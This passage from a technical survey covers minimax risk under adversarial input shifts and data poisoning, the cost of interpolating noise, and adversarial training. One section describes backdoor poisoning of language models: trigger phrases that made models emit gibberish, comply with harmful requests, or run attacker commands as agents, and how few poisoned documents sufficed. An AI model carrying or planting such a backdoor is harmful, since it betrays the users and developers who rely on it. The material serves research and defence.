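This argument doesn't involve the noise or the sample size, and it applies even to a learner who knows the starting function exactly, so more data can't reduce the attack term. To treat both terms together, Peng and Yang surround the starting function with many similar ones that a learner can't tell apart from n samples, and apply a localized form of Fano's method, a standard tool for minimax lower bounds.

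### The earlier result for the largest error

A year earlier, in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, Peng and Yang had solved the problem for a stricter measure of harm, the largest error over all inputs and all permitted shifts. For Hölder functions, the minimax rate under this measure is

r^min(1, β) + (ln n/n)^(β/(2β+d)).

Squaring it gives an upper bound for the adversarial L2 risk with a logarithm in the estimation term. The earlier paper left open whether that bound was optimal, and the later paper removed the logarithm, which showed that the earlier bound was not optimal.

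The proof is short because the two suprema can be taken in either order. The worst error at a received input x′ is then the distance from f̂(x′) to the midpoint of f*'s range around x′, plus half the width of that range. The midpoint rule described earlier makes that distance zero, so it is the best choice for a learner who knows f*.

A learner who doesn't know f* can use a plug-in estimator, which applies the same rule to an ordinary estimate f̃. Suppose r is 5 square metres, a visitor enters 75, and the site's initial estimates for flats of 70 to 80 square metres range from €340,000 to €390,000. The site then quotes the midpoint, €365,000, regardless of its initial estimate for 75 square metres.

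If f̃ is never off by more than e, neither is its midpoint. The risk of the plug-in estimator is therefore at most the ordinary largest error of f̃ plus half the largest range of f* over any neighbourhood. Every estimator's risk is at least its own ordinary largest error and at least that half-range. The sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one, so the plug-in estimator is close to the best possible whenever f̃ is. The result holds for very general function classes and sets of shifts, but the learner has to know the set of shifts.

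It also covers functions that are rougher in some directions than in others. If coordinate i has smoothness βᵢ up to 1 and the attacker can change it by rᵢ, the attack term is the largest of the values rᵢ^βᵢ. For example, a shift of 0.01 gives a value of about 0.01 in a coordinate with smoothness 1 and about 0.1 in one with smoothness 0.5. A small shift in a rougher coordinate can therefore do more harm than a much larger shift in a smoother one.

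In simulations with two inputs, Peng and Yang compared the plug-in estimator with ordinary local linear regression and with a version that penalises steep slopes within each window. When f* was the distance from the centre of the square and n = 200, the risk was 0.0273 for local linear regression, 0.0271 with the penalty and 0.0221 for the plug-in estimator. (The paper gives the radius as 0.5, but the simulated radii only went up to 0.1, so the correct value is probably 0.05.) The penalty hardly helped because it flattens each local fit without limiting how much neighbouring fits differ. For the distance function, the risk rose roughly linearly with r. For f*(x₁, x₂) = √(x₁x₂), which has smoothness 0.5, it followed a concave curve. Both shapes match the predicted attack terms.

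### What theory says about adversarial training

Practitioners mostly use adversarial training rather than either of these estimators. It fits a model by minimising its loss on worst-case shifted versions of the training inputs. The loss compares the model's output with the observed Y, so the simulated attacker sees Y, unlike the attacker in R_r.

The most relevant upper bounds come from Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*. They study neural networks with a cap on the size of the weights, which also caps how steep the fitted function can be. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to r. For squared loss and β at least 1, they prove that the trained network's standard L2 risk is at most of order

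n^(−2β/(2d+5β)) + r · n^((d+1)/(2d+5β)),

up to logarithmic factors. The same bound holds for the adversarial excess risk, which is the network's risk against an attacker who sees Y, minus the lowest such risk that any function in the comparison class can achieve.

For β = d = 1 and n = 10,000, the part of the bound without r is about 0.07, about thirty times the minimax rate of 0.0022. The part with r is about 14r, which is 1.4 at r = 0.1 and makes the bound useless at that radius. For a fixed r, the bound gets worse as n grows, because the cap on steepness loosens with n. For r up to about n^(−4/7), or 0.005 here, the part with r is no larger than the part without it. The cap on steepness then also limits how much an attacker can gain by moving the input, so R_r is at most of order 0.07 as well.

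These figures are limits on what the proof guarantees and may reveal little about how adversarial training performs. Liu and colleagues state that they do not know whether their bound is tight. Their only lower bound was the ordinary minimax rate, and they conjectured that the true lower bound is higher and depends on the size of the attack. Peng and Yang's theorem partly confirms this for R_r, because the rate depends on r only above the critical radius. Below that radius, their estimator achieves the ordinary rate, so no higher lower bound can hold for estimators in general, though one could still hold for networks with capped weights.

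Peng and Yang list whether adversarial training is optimal as an open problem, and no theorem published by late 2026 appears to have settled it. The ordinary version may not be optimal, since Imaizumi (2023) found in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* that it makes neural estimators inconsistent, meaning their error doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

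Training against an attacker who sees Y can distort the fit, even when the true function is the line f*(x) = x. Let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with normal noise of variance 1 and r = 0.01, and let the learner have unlimited data and a model flexible enough to bend the line. Where the fitted function has slope 1, knowing the noise lets the attacker raise the expected loss by about 1.6r. The learner can avoid this increase near the ends of the interval by flattening the function over a stretch of length a at each end. Each flat stretch reduces the expected loss under attack by about 1.6ra but adds a squared error of a³/3. The net reduction is largest when a = √(1.6r), about 0.126.

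The trained function is then flat over a quarter of the interval. Its squared error at clean inputs is 2a³/3, about 0.0013, while the true line has an adversarial L2 risk of 0.0001. This error is of order r^(3/2), which is larger than r² when r is small, so with enough data and substantial noise, ordinary adversarial training of a flexible model should fail to reach the minimax rate. Without noise, flattening the ends would barely reduce the adversarial training loss.

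TRADES avoids this problem because its penalty compares f̂(X′) with f̂(X), never with Y. With unlimited data, the function that minimises the TRADES objective has a TRADES excess no larger than that of f*, which is at most (Lr)² when f* is Lipschitz. By the inequality between TRADES and the adversarial L2 risk, R_r is then at most 2(Lr)², which is the right order. It remains to be proved that the estimation error also has the right order when the sample is finite.

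Imaizumi proposes a different fix, a corrected form of adversarial training, and proves that its largest error over all inputs converges at the optimal rate. The theorem applies to clean test inputs. But if the squared largest error also converges at the corresponding rate, the decomposition used for the upper bound extends the result to future X-attacks, losing only a logarithmic factor.

### The two threats in numbers

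For Lipschitz functions of one input, the minimax rates under the two threats share the estimation term n^(−2/3) but have different attack terms. The attack term is r² for a future X-attack and, by Zhao and Wan's result, (m/n)^(3/2) for poisoned outputs, up to logarithms. The table compares them in orders of magnitude, with all constants set to 1.

| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation term | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
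| Future X-attack, r = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Poisoning, m = 464 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Poisoning, 4.64% of the sample | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Radius at which the attack term equals the estimation term | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Number of altered samples at which it does | 170 | 2,200 |

At n = 10,000, a shift of 0.1 and 464 false outputs do about equal harm, each roughly five times the estimation term. At n = 1,000,000, the same 464 false outputs are a much smaller share of the data, and their effect drops to a tenth of the estimation term. The shift of 0.1 does as much harm as before, which is now 100 times the estimation term. The radius of the shift would have to shrink from 0.1 to about 0.003 for its attack term to fall as low as the poisoner's.

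Collecting more data therefore defends against a poisoner with a fixed number of false samples, such as someone who once gained access to a batch of the website's records, but not against one who supplies a fixed share of everything the site collects. If 4.64% of the outputs remain false as the sample grows, the attack term stays at 0.01, just as it does for a seller who can always misstate the floor area by a tenth of its range.

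## Why can an exact fit to clean data fail under a future X-attack?

A future X-attacker needs no false training data, because a learner can create weak points by fitting genuine outputs too closely. Suppose f* = 0 everywhere, the noise is normal with variance 1, and 1,000 training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Every output is genuine, so the poisoning budget is m = 0. Let f̂ equal the observed output at each training input and 0 everywhere else.

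A new X almost never coincides with a training input, so the standard risk is 0. But an attacker with r = 0.001 can reach two training inputs from almost every X. Since f* = 0, the values of f̂ there are pure noise, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and the attacker picks the one further from zero. The adversarial L2 risk is therefore

E max(ξ₁², ξ₂²) = 1 + ½ · E|ξ₁² − ξ₂²| = 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64.

The first step uses the formula for the larger of two numbers. The second step factors ξ₁² − ξ₂² into (ξ₁ − ξ₂)(ξ₁ + ξ₂). These factors are independent normal variables with variance 2, and each has mean absolute value 2/√π.

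Without the 1,000 fitted points, f̂ would be 0 everywhere and its risk would be 0 at every radius, so the entire 1.64 comes from fitting noise. The earlier example needed about exp(n) isolated wrong values, which were placed arbitrarily. Here n points are enough, and they come from fitting the training data exactly.

### Why exact fits looked harmless

An interpolating estimator passes through every training output, or within δ of it. Large neural networks often reach almost zero training error and still predict well on new inputs, even though textbooks traditionally warn against exact fits because they follow the noise. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

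Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) proved in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* that an exact fit can be optimal in standard L2 risk. Their estimator at x is a weighted average of the training outputs within radius h, where a point at distance t from x gets the weight (t/h)^(−a), with a between 0 and d/2. As x approaches a training input, that point's weight grows without limit, so the estimate there equals the observed output. The estimator achieves the minimax rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for β up to 2, with an extra smoothness condition on the input density when β exceeds 1.

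This works because each training point dominates only a tiny region. With d = 1, n = 10,000, h = 0.05 and a = 0.49, a window holds about 1,000 points. One of them receives half the total weight only if x is within about 0.00000001 of it. Together, the 10,000 regions cover about 0.02% of the interval. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes the result as a smooth estimate with small "spikes" at the data points. A new input rarely lands on a spike, but an attacker who can move it by up to r = 0.001 has about 20 spikes within reach.

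### The price of interpolation

Perhaps a cleverer interpolating estimator could avoid this weakness. Peng and Yang rule that out in their 2026 paper. Over a Hölder class with smoothness β, the highest adversarial L2 risk of the best estimator that stays within δ of every output is of order

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + ∫ E max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² dx.

The maximum runs over the training inputs within r of x, and the subscript + turns negative values into 0. The terms before the integral are the optimal rate for all estimators, so the integral is the additional risk from interpolation.

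The lower bound can be proved using f* = 0 and normal noise, so that the output at Xᵢ is the noise ξᵢ. If f̂ is within δ of that output, then its size at Xᵢ is at least |ξᵢ| − δ, regardless of its values between the training inputs. The attacker moves X to the training input within reach that has the largest noise. This argument does not depend on the learning method.

To show that the bound is achievable, Peng and Yang start from an estimator with the optimal rate, such as the piecewise local polynomial. They change its values only at the training inputs, just enough to bring each value within δ of the corresponding output. They also construct continuous and differentiable versions, which confine the change to very small neighbourhoods of the training inputs and have the same rate.

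The same construction distinguishes future X-attacks from poisoning. Suppose we change the Huber-loss estimator, which tolerates a limited number of false outputs, only at the training inputs so that it fits every output exactly. Its poisoning risk stays the same, because a clean new X almost never coincides with a training input. But its adversarial L2 risk now includes the full increase caused by interpolation, even if nobody has altered the data.

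### How close is too close?

The price depends on the tolerance δ. Peng and Yang distinguish three regimes.

| Fit | Tolerance δ | Adversarial L2 risk of the best such estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | At least a constant times √(ln n) | Same order as the best risk of any estimator |
| Moderate | Between a constant and a constant times (ln n)^t, with t below 1/2 | Falls more slowly than any power of n once r reaches order n^(−1/d) |
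| Close | At most a constant times the noise level σ | Extra term of order n·r^d, and no convergence once r reaches order n^(−1/d) |

A loose fit hardly counts as interpolation. Among 10,000 normal noise values, the largest is typically about 4σ, so an ordinary local average that stays near f* already comes within about 4σ of every output. The favourable result in the top row therefore gives little reassurance about a model trained to almost zero error.

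For close fits, the term n·r^d reflects how many training inputs the attacker can expect to reach. If this number is small, it is also roughly the probability of reaching one. Reaching one produces a squared error of order σ². Once r is of order n^(−1/d), the attacker can reach a training input from a substantial share of inputs, and the risk stays above a positive constant however large n becomes. When n·r^d exceeds some multiple of ln n, the risk is of order ln(n·r^d) and grows without limit. An estimator that always returned 0 would then do better, because f* is bounded.

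These radii can be extremely small. For β = d = 1 and n = 10,000, the critical radius is 0.046 for estimators in general but n^(−5/3), or about 0.0000002, for close fits, and their convergence fails at a radius of about 0.0001.

The gap narrows in higher dimensions because the same number of training inputs is spread over much more space. With d = 10 and the same n and β, the critical radii are about 0.46 and 0.34. Peng and Yang call this a blessing of dimensionality.

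### Why more data can raise the risk

More data can raise the risk of exact fits, even though for estimators in general it lowers the minimax risk or leaves its order unchanged. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The example with f* = 0 shows how it happens if the attack radius stays at 0.001.

| Training inputs n | Average number within reach of X | Adversarial L2 risk |
|---|---|---|
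| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 9.0 |

With 100 training inputs, only a fifth of all X have one within the attacker's reach. With 1,000 or more, nearly every X has training inputs within reach, and each increase gives the attacker more noise values to choose from. The largest squared value among K noise values grows roughly in proportion to ln K, so the risk keeps rising, but slowly.

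Peng and Yang's earlier simulation, which fitted local polynomials to noisy values of x³ − x, was part of a larger comparison that also tested the effect of sample size. The comparison covered six methods and three regression functions, with noise of variance 0.5 and 100 repetitions. Besides the local polynomial, two methods modified its fit at the training inputs, one to come within about 0.91 of every output and the other within 0.3. The remaining three fit the data exactly: a local polynomial with a singular kernel like the one in Belkin and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour rule, which returns the output of the closest training input, and a two-layer neural network with the smallest possible weights. The results for f*(x) = x³ − x and n = 80 were as follows.

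| Method | Loss at r = 0 | Loss at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, within 0.91 of every output | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, within 0.3 of every output | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-weight network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The top three methods differ only at the 80 training inputs, so testing on clean inputs could not distinguish them. At r = 0.05, the closest of these fits has three times the loss of the plain local polynomial. The singular kernel also does well on clean inputs, but its loss rises ninefold under attack. The nearest-neighbour rule and the network already perform poorly without an attacker, so their failure is not specific to future X-attacks. The network's results varied widely between repetitions.

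For f*(x) = x + cos(3x) at r = 0.1, increasing the sample size n from 80 to 300 reduced the loss of the local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121 but increased that of the singular kernel from 1.233 to 2.246.

Noise at the training inputs within the attacker's reach explains almost all of the singular kernel's losses. An interval of radius 0.1 covers a twentieth of the input range, so it contains on average 4 training inputs when n = 80 and 15 when n = 300. If f* were flat, the expected largest squared noise value in the interval would be about 1.17 for n = 80 and 2.20 for n = 300. Both values are within about 6% of the measured losses.

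### A network trained on car data

In the fuel consumption experiment mentioned earlier, Peng and Yang trained a neural network with three hidden layers on the Auto MPG data. They randomly split the 392 cars into 300 for training and 92 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. With weight and horsepower as the only predictors, the median standard error rose from 0.595 after 30 epochs (passes through the training data) to 0.681 after 1,000, while the adversarial error at r = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Someone who tracked only the standard error would see a 14% rise and miss that the adversarial error had more than doubled.

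Both errors use the observed Y, so the simulated attacker is output-aware. This could exaggerate the increase, but it can't account for all of it. The earlier bounds for such attackers put the measured adversarial error between R_r + σ² and (√R_r + σ)². If the medians are close to the expected errors and σ² is 0.5, R_r rose from at most 0.81 to at least 1.08. The bounds also imply a rise for any other noise variance. The medians are less certain, since the reported standard error of the final figure is 1.213.

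When the network used all the predictors, both errors were lower and the adversarial error grew less sharply. Peng and Yang see this as a sign that higher dimension helps. But informative predictors also leave less of Y unexplained, so there is less noise to fit. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### What follows for deep networks?

Peng and Yang derive a corollary about deep neural networks from their theorem. The corollary is narrower than their conclusion that no change of architecture can give an interpolating network optimal robustness.

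The corollary requires the total squared training error, summed over all n samples, to stay below a fixed multiple of σ². This guarantees that every output is within a constant times σ of the fit. Practitioners usually report the average error instead. An average squared error of 0.01 sounds like a near-perfect fit, but with n = 10,000 and σ² = 1 the total is 100, so the corollary doesn't cover such a network. If the average stayed the same, the total would grow in proportion to n.

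Such a network can still be unsafe. In the example with 1,000 evenly spaced inputs and f* = 0, the average squared training output is about 1. If the average squared training error is 0.01, the average of f̂² at the training inputs is at least about (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. An attacker with r = 0.001 can reach two training inputs and choose the one where f̂² is larger, so the adversarial risk is at least about 0.81.

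The risk can stay bounded even when the average training error is small. For example, a learner could fit the noise exactly up to a size of 2.05 and clip anything larger to that size. The average squared training error would be about 0.01, and the risk would never exceed 4.2, however many samples the learner collected.

The corollary also concerns the worst f* in the Hölder class, so a network might still be robust for the function it has to learn. Hou and colleagues give an argument about exact fits that applies to every bounded f*. If |f*| is at most C, then over a ball that contains several training inputs, the range of an exact fit is at least the gap between the largest and smallest noise values there, minus 2C. By the midpoint-and-range identity, the worst error is at least half that range. With normal noise, the adversarial risk is at least of order ln(n·r^d) once n·r^d is large. The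 theorem covers one particular interpolating estimator, but this step uses only the exact fit.

High dimension is a more serious obstacle to explaining image classifiers' failures this way. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. For these numbers, n^(−1/d) is about 0.996, nearly the full range of a pixel value, yet shifts of 0.031 defeated the noise-trained network described earlier. At that radius, n·r^d is practically zero. Real images may occupy a region of much lower dimension, where neighbours are closer, but then the assumption of positive density over the whole cube fails. Clear photographs also have little label noise to fit. Interpolation may contribute to image networks' fragility, but the theorem does not establish that it does.

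### Stopping before the noise

If fitting noise causes the damage, stopping training early might avoid it. Hou and colleagues prove that this works for very wide networks, whose training the neural tangent kernel approximates. They assume that f* belongs to a Sobolev space of smoothness s > d/2, which for a whole number s means that its derivatives up to order s are square-integrable.

Training splits the outputs into components, each with an eigenvalue λ of the kernel matrix. After training time t, the network has fitted a share 1 − exp(−tλ/n) of each component. At t = 100, it has fitted more than 99.99% of a component with λ/n = 0.1 but only 1% of one with λ/n = 0.0001. Smooth patterns tend to have large eigenvalues, while fitting the noise at individual points also requires the components with small ones. So for a period, the network has learned most of f* and little of the noise.

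Stopping at t = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) gives an adversarial L2 risk of order

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

which Hou and colleagues show to be the minimax rate for this class. No adversarial training is necessary, but the stopping time depends on s, which a learner would rarely know.

If training continues forever, the network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the smoothest exact fit by the kernel's measure of smoothness. The lower bound of order ln(n·r^d) applies in this limit and at any finite time beyond n^(6/d+1). For d = s = 1 and n = 10,000, the recommended stopping time is about 464 and harm is proved only for times beyond 10^28, with no theorem covering the times in between.

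Experiments suggest that the harm begins much sooner than the proof requires. Hou and colleagues computed the kernel dynamics for a noisy sine curve, a function of five inputs and a diabetes data set with ten predictors. In all three, the adversarial risk fell and then rose again as training continued. The rise was steep for the sine curve, while in the other two the risk levelled off at a higher value. They also tried to repair the overtrained model by combining its predictions at randomly shifted inputs, which kept the risk stable for the sine curve but worked poorly on the other data. In Peng and Yang's car experiment, the best stopping point was after 20 epochs for adversarial error and 30 for standard error.

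*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that, even without an attacker, ordinary wide networks with a fixed input dimension have a standard risk that does not vanish once they fit an appreciable part of the noise. Their spikes are too wide, because each affects a volume of order 1/n and there are about n of them. The paper proposes using the narrow spikes described earlier instead. Adding a small, rapid oscillation to the activation function gives networks these narrow spikes, but a future X-attacker can still reach them.

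### Earlier results for linear models

Researchers first connected exact fits to adversarial risk in linear regression with more coefficients than samples. In this setting, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

In this setting, an exact fit can be harmful even when there is no noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved that a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients, can lower the risk under attacks that change the input without changing the true output.

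We can apply their risk formula to a simple case. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, the true coefficient vector has length 1, and there are twice as many coefficients as samples. The shortest exact fit recovers half of the true vector and adds an error of length 0.5 at right angles to it. For large samples, its standard risk is 0.50, and its risk under attacks of length 0.4 is about 0.77. Shrinking all its coefficients by a fifth raises the standard risk to 0.52 but lowers the risk under attack to 0.73. The error here comes from having too few samples to determine the coefficients. Peng and Yang's theorem relies on a different mechanism, because the extra risk from interpolation in that theorem vanishes without noise.

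Noise makes the damage much larger. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) gives conditions under which the standard risk of the shortest exact fit tends to zero while its adversarial risk tends to infinity. Suppose f* = 0, the noise has variance 1, and 1,000 samples each have a million independent inputs with variance 0.000001. The input vectors then have length about 1 and are almost at right angles to each other, so the fit can absorb each sample's noise separately. The squared length of the coefficient vector is about 1,000. A fresh input is also nearly at right angles to this vector, so the standard risk is only about 0.001. An attacker with r = 0.1 can shift the input along the vector, which gives a risk of about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

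A ridge penalty does not always solve this problem. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, for every choice of penalty, either the adversarial risk diverges or the standard risk converges more slowly than it does for the exact fit.

For classification, however, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal standard and adversarial risk, provided that the shifts are moderate. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies the same question for a type of neural network used on images. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference between the 2021 theorem and their own result to the theorem's low noise level. An exact fit also requires less in classification, because a classifier only has to put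 each training point on the side of the boundary that matches its label, while an exact fit in regression has to reproduce every noise value.

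## Which attacks cross the line between training and test time, and do defences carry over?

An exact fit turns noise in unpoisoned data into weak points that a future X-attacker can exploit. A poisoner can also plant such a point. Suppose the website with the flats uses an exact fit with very narrow spikes, and an attacker enters one invented sale, a flat of 70.013 square metres for €900,000. Estimates for other floor areas hardly change, so tests on ordinary flats are unlikely to detect the fake sale. Anyone who later types 70.013 gets an estimate of €900,000.

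The attacker here controls both a training sample and a later input, so neither P_m nor R_r describes the harm. The table lists this attack and four others that are hard to classify as training-time or test-time. In each formula, the supremum is over the altered samples S̃ that the attacker's budget allows. The rule t adds a trigger to an input, and x₀ is a single input that the attacker knows in advance.

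| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Up to m training samples, then a new input, which becomes t(X) | Before and after fitting | E_S sup E_X [f̂_S̃(t(X)) − f*(X)]² |
| Poisoning aimed at x₀ | Up to m training samples | Before fitting | E_S sup [f̂_S̃(x₀) − f*(x₀)]² |
| False examples in a prompt | Up to m of the examples | After the model's training, before its answer | E_S E_X sup [f̂_S̃(X) − f*(X)]² |
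| Bounded shifts of training inputs | Every training input, by at most r | Before fitting | E_S sup E_X [f̂_S̃(X) − f*(X)]² |
| Shifted inputs that enter the next training set | New inputs, by at most r | After one fit and before the next | R_r now, then the risk in the row above |

### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker wants large error on inputs with the trigger and ordinary standard risk on all others. Unlike a future X-attacker, this attacker doesn't have to search f̂ for a weak point, and the triggered input t(X) may be far from X.

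Smoothing makes a backdoor harder to hide among ordinary inputs. If the website averaged the invented sale with 20 real ones of about €350,000, every estimate in that window would rise by about €26,000, and somebody might notice. But the attacker could put the false sales where there are no real ones, for instance by listing each flat with nine balconies. A local average for flats with nine balconies would then include only false sales, however many real sales the site collected elsewhere.

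Large language models have many such empty regions. Developers pretrain these models on huge collections of web text, which outsiders can influence, and then fine-tune them on smaller, selected data sets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number or the fraction of poisoned documents. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight configurations, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

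The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

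The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Further training on only clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

These results differ from those for nonparametric regression, where the fraction m/n determines the attack term. The difference may arise because the regression theorems assume that honest inputs have positive density everywhere, so every window gains honest outputs as n grows. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so more of it adds almost no evidence against the false association. This is only an analogy, since one false sample in an empty window would be enough to corrupt a local average, whereas Souly and colleagues suspect that a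 language model needs a certain number of successive training updates on poisoned data.

The poisoned fraction does matter for a model's quality on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and found that the relative rise in clean perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of ε, with a non-integer exponent that varied with model size and training time. A smooth training problem would normally give an exponent of 2, because the best parameters move by an amount proportional to ε and the clean loss is flat at its minimum. Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme data values can break this rule in a version of linear regression.

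### What later experiments changed

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number and fraction of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 were 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. This supports the view that the count matters, but also shows that 250 is not a universal threshold. The clean examples kept the behaviour confined to inputs with the trigger.

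Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned set that failed to produce a backdoor on its own could produce a reliable one after they mixed in clean examples of the same task and format. Without the clean examples, any feature the poisoned ones share could explain the unusual behaviour. The clean examples share all those features except the trigger, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. A filter that scores each example separately can therefore underestimate the effect of training on the whole set.

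Souly and colleagues left open whether a pretraining backdoor survives the later stages of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, at a rate of 0.1%. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt contained the attacker's command. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%.

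The rare-string backdoor nearly disappeared at lower poisoning rates. In single runs of the largest model, success fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish. The number of documents needed evidently depends on what the backdoor has to do and on the training that follows. Because Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens at every model size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data.

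### Poisoning aimed at one input

A poisoner who cares about only one flat, such as a neighbour's, can put the whole budget into one window. The attack happens entirely before fitting, but its risk is not averaged over X, so the harm is not diluted.

Zhao and Wan's results on the largest error over all inputs cover this case. If f* is Lipschitz, their Huber-loss estimator with a suitably wide window has a largest error of order

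(m/n)^(1/(d+1)) + n^(−1/(d+2)),

up to logarithms, and this bound applies wherever x₀ lies. A hidden bump centred on x₀ shows that no method can improve on the attack term. With d = 1 and 1% of the outputs false, the error at x₀ is of order 0.1, compared with a root-mean-square error over all inputs of about 0.03 from the attack.

With constants set to 1, an attacker needs about n·a^(d+1) false outputs to cause an error of a at x₀, where d is the number of input coordinates. For n = 10,000 and one coordinate, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 false outputs. With ten coordinates, an error of 0.5 takes only about five, because so few honest samples lie near x₀. But the ordinary estimation error with ten coordinates is already about 0.46, so the attacker gains less than it might seem.

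### Examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Altering those examples is a test-time attack because the model has already been trained. It is also data poisoning because the examples serve as training data for the task.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues studied this with linear regression in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024). They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on prompts that each contained 40 input-output pairs and a new input. Each input had 20 coordinates, and the outputs had no noise.

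For a simplified transformer with one linear layer, earlier researchers had shown that training produces a single step of gradient descent on the examples. Its prediction has the form

f̂(x) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ · xᵢᵀAx,

where A is a fixed matrix. An attacker who replaces one example can force any prediction. Changing its output yᵢ by c changes the prediction by c·xᵢᵀAx/n, so the attacker only has to solve for c, which is possible unless xᵢᵀAx happens to be zero. If A is close to the identity matrix, moving the prediction by 10 typically takes a false output of about 90, some twenty times the size of an honest one. Alternatively, the attacker can keep an ordinary output and choose an extreme input. Anwar and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares shares this weakness, because its predictions are also linear in the outputs.

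They then tested larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. Altering one example's input usually brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, while attacks on outputs usually had to alter several examples. Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed proportion. This matches the regression theorems but differs from the backdoor results, presumably because the unaltered examples are directly relevant to the new input.

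The attacker sees the new input before altering the training examples, so the supremum belongs inside the average over X. Zhao and Wan's printed definition of poisoning risk fits this attack, although it does not match their theorem.

Adversarial training carried over well. Anwar and colleagues trained the transformers on altered prompts so that the models could learn a more robust way of using examples. Training with three altered examples gave substantial protection even when the attacker altered seven. Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly after training against altered inputs and moderately after training against altered outputs. These results may not extend to real language tasks, which are far less regular than linear regression.

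### When every training input moves slightly

A poisoner usually changes a few training samples by any amount. A "delusive" attacker instead moves every training input by at most r and leaves the outputs correct. Researchers also call such data "unlearnable", especially when its owner alters it to stop others from training on it. The limit r is borrowed from the future X-attack, but the delusive attacker acts before the model is fitted.

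Tiny shifts in the training inputs can do lasting damage to a flexible learner. Let f* = 0, let the noise be normal with variance 1, and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into cells of width r. Within each cell, the attacker moves the samples with positive noise into the left half and those with negative noise into the right half. The average output is then about 0.8 in every left half and −0.8 in every right half. A local average with a window much narrower than r learns these stripes and has a squared error of about 0.64 at clean inputs, while a window much wider than r averages them away. The usual bandwidth of n^(−1/3) shrinks as data accumulates, so stripes with r = 0.01 start to appear in the fit once n passes roughly a million.

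Adversarial training also removes them. On the altered data, the stripes have an average squared loss of 0.36 and the true function has a loss of 1, so ordinary training selects the stripes. If a simulated attacker can move each altered input by up to r, it can always reach a stripe of the opposite sign, which raises the loss of the stripes to 2.9, while that of the true function stays at 1.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general guarantee in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. Write X̃ for the altered version of X, and take any fixed function f. Since X̃ is within r of X, X is also within r of X̃, and Y has not changed. The original input is therefore one of the points that the maximum over the ball around X̃ takes into account, so

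[f(X) − Y]² ≤ sup [f(X′) − Y]², over all X′ within r of X̃.

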